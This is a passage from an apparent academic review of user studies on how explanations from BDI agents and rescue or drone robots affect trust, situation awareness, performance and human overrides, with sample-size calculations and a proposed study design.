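Another Delft experiment found higher satisfaction alongside worse performance. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, divided 60 people among four versions of a rescue robot. One version gave more reasons whenever it predicted that the person would do badly. People who worked with this version were more satisfied than those whose robot varied its explanations at random (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5), but they scored fewer points for rescuing victims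 (19.2 against 25.0). Verhagen and colleagues think the extra text slowed down people who were already struggling.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests which measures are closer to performance. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) paired each of 72 people with one of four robot teammates. The first was silent except when it needed help, the second reported what it was doing, and the third also gave reasons. The fourth gave each reason only once and sent fewer messages when time was short. Each person did one task in which the work was divided and another in which they and the robot depended on each other.

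People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better. Adding reasons made no significant difference to either rating. SAGAT scores, as the percentage of questions answered correctly, showed a more complicated pattern:

| Robot | Divided work | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Reported actions | 42% | 59% |
| Reported actions and gave reasons | 47% | 71% |
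| Adapted its messages | 44% | 69% |

When people and the robot divided the work, most of the gain in awareness came from hearing what the robot was doing. Most questions had five possible answers, and people with the silent robot did no better than guessing. When people and the robot shared the work, only the robot that always gave reasons produced significantly better awareness than the silent one.

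Team performance did not differ significantly among the four robots. Across all participants, people with better situation awareness tended to perform better, but trust did not predict performance. In the shared task, each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of performance, so the 15-point gain in awareness from reasons would correspond to about four points of performance. A difference that small would be hard to detect with 18 people per robot. The link is only a correlation, but it makes SAGAT a better guide to performance than a trust rating, at least in this task.

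Team performance is also an imperfect measure of whether an explanation helped. In Kap's experiment, people with more gaming experience saved more survivors. A team can also score well with a supervisor who accepts everything and would miss the one serious error.

### Reading, watching and taking part

The studies also differ in what they allowed participants to do. In this table, "explanations only" means that people read explanations in BDI terms but did not see a BDI agent at work:

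| Study | What participants did | Participants | BDI agent? | Could they override it? | Group without explanations? | Planted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broekens and colleagues | Rated explanations of a simulated cook | 30 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Read about a phone assistant | 74 volunteers | Explanations only | No | No | No |
| Winikoff | Read about a robot and a drone | 104 crowd workers | Explanations only | No | Yes | No |
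| Wang, Calandra and Klös | Read about a kitchen robot | 33 from academic institutions | Explanations only | No | No | No |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | Watched videos of underwater missions | 21 professionals | No | No | No | No |
| Mualla and colleagues | Watched videos of delivery drones | 90 volunteers | Yes | No | Only in an earlier experiment | No |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Watched videos of search drones | 78 crowd workers, 7 experienced people | No | No | No | Yes |
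| Harbers and colleagues | Worked beside an agent | 16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman | Worked beside a robot | 72 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Worked beside a robot | 60 | No | Could reject suggestions | No | No |
| Kap | Led a rescue team | 46 | No | Could reject advice | No | No |
| Pietroianu | Supervised a firefighting robot | 40 | No | Yes | No | No |
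| Tatasciore and colleagues | Accepted or rejected a plan | 73 and 88 students | No | Had to choose each time | No, but one condition showed less reasoning | Yes |
| Bahodi and colleagues | Steered straying robots | 21, mostly students | No | Yes | Tested alerts, not explanations | Yes |

None of these studies let people override a BDI agent. Bahodi and colleagues came closest to the design needed to test overrides, but they tested warning icons rather than explanations.

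Written scenarios cost little to produce and give every participant the same facts. They suit questions about wording, such as which of two explanations people find clearer. A video adds time pressure and competition for attention, but viewers still have nothing to lose by accepting a false report. In a simulator, people can act on what they believe, and the researchers know the true state of the simulated world at every moment.

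None of the studies in the table was a field trial. A field trial would add real sensor faults and real consequences, but it would have few participants and few errors. Researchers could also find it hard to establish afterwards which decisions were wrong.

Crowd workers make large samples affordable, but Agrawal and Cleland-Huang had to discard more than a quarter of the responses from people who had passed their screening test, mostly because the answers were vague or irrelevant. Trained operators are scarce, and they may want different information than crowd workers do. The seven experienced participants in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study came from the researchers' personal networks. They watched all five videos, so practice may have helped them with the later ones.

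The choice of comparison group also matters. Winikoff included a group that got no explanation, which showed that contrastive explanations increased trust significantly compared with full explanations but not compared with none. A group that sees nothing at all can also mislead, because it lacks status reports as well as reasons. Harbers and colleagues avoided this problem by having the agent report its actions in both versions.

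### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 64% of people really do notice both events with minimal explanations and 48% with detailed ones, as in the DroneResponse videos. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (the study's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
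  = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2496) / 0.16²
  = 147
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 150. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang had 78 crowd workers for five videos, or about 16 per video. With 16 people per group, the chance of detecting the difference is about 15%. The 95% confidence interval for a measured difference of 16 points would run from about 18 points in the opposite direction to 50 points in the expected one. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from minimal explanations, no benefit or some harm.

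For a study of overrides, the number of wrong decisions matters as well as the number of people. To detect a change from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong decisions stopped, the same formula requires 94 wrong decisions per group if each person faces only one. If each person faces five, the researchers need fewer people but more decisions in total, because a careless supervisor may miss all five. The usual correction multiplies the number of decisions by:

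```
1 + (wrong decisions per person − 1) × correlation
```

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are across decisions. If it is 0.2 and each person sees five wrong decisions, the multiplier is 1.8, and each group needs about 170 wrong decisions, or 34 people. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, each person has to supervise 25 decisions to see five wrong ones. If it is wrong 5% of the time, which may be more realistic, each has to supervise 100.

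### A scoresheet for explainable agents

Before testing an explanation on people, researchers should record what the system can explain and how reliably. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, provide a form for this. Despite its name, it does not produce a number. It covers:

- access to the source code, any training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field;
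- whether the explanations reliably match the system's reasoning, and what the developers did to ensure this;
- general information about how the system works and how well;
- whether individual explanations are interactive, suit different users, and state their confidence and how far they generalise;
- the concepts they use, such as beliefs, goals and preferences;
- the questions the system can answer, including "why?", "why not?", contrastive and "what if?" questions;
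- how much of the work of producing an explanation is automatic.

The search drone would score well on reliability if its explanations came straight from its log. It could answer "why?" and contrastive questions about past actions, but not "what if?" questions, and its explanations would not include the confidence level of the camera's detections.

The scoresheet gives more detail on explanations than IEEE P7001, an engineering standard for transparency. For ordinary users, the standard's levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs and situation). A higher level means a system can do more, but doesn't guarantee better results. People who used the rescue robot that adapted its explanations to their performance scored lower than those who used one that varied them at random, even though the adaptive robot was closer to level 5.

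### What a decisive study would contain

To find out whether explanations improve overrides of BDI agents, a study would need the following:

- **A working BDI agent.** Software should generate the explanations from the agent's trace, and the researchers should check them against its log.
- **Participants on the loop.** They should be able to correct a belief, change a goal, impose a plan or take control. If they do nothing, the agent's decision should stand. They should also have other work to do, as real supervisors would.
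- **Several kinds of planted error.** These should include a false belief, an outdated goal and a poor choice between available plans. For some errors, the evidence should be in the explanation. For others, such as a cable that the camera has missed, it should be available only elsewhere.
- **Right decisions that look wrong.** A drone that slows down for real mist is an example. Without such cases, participants could score well by stopping anything unusual.
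- **Suitable comparison groups.** One group should see the agent's status without reasons. Another could see uninformative text of the same length as the explanations, to separate the value of the reasons from the effect of having more to read.
- **Both override rates as the main outcome.** The researchers should also record how quickly people intervened, whether they chose a suitable correction and whether the agent later undid it. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and workload can help to interpret the results but cannot replace them.

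Before starting, the researchers would have to decide how large an increase in needless stops they would tolerate. If the limit were five percentage points, for example, the whole confidence interval for the increase would have to lie below five. A non-significant increase would not show that explanations did no harm, because a small study could easily miss a real increase.

With the figures in the sample-size example, a study would need 68 people for two groups or 102 for three. Crowd workers could take part in a first version, but a second should use trained operators, even if that means recruiting from several organisations. But participants who see a planted error in every five decisions will soon learn to expect errors, and may check more carefully than an operator whose drone has been right all month. The researchers could test for this by giving some participants a long run of right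 decisions before the first error.
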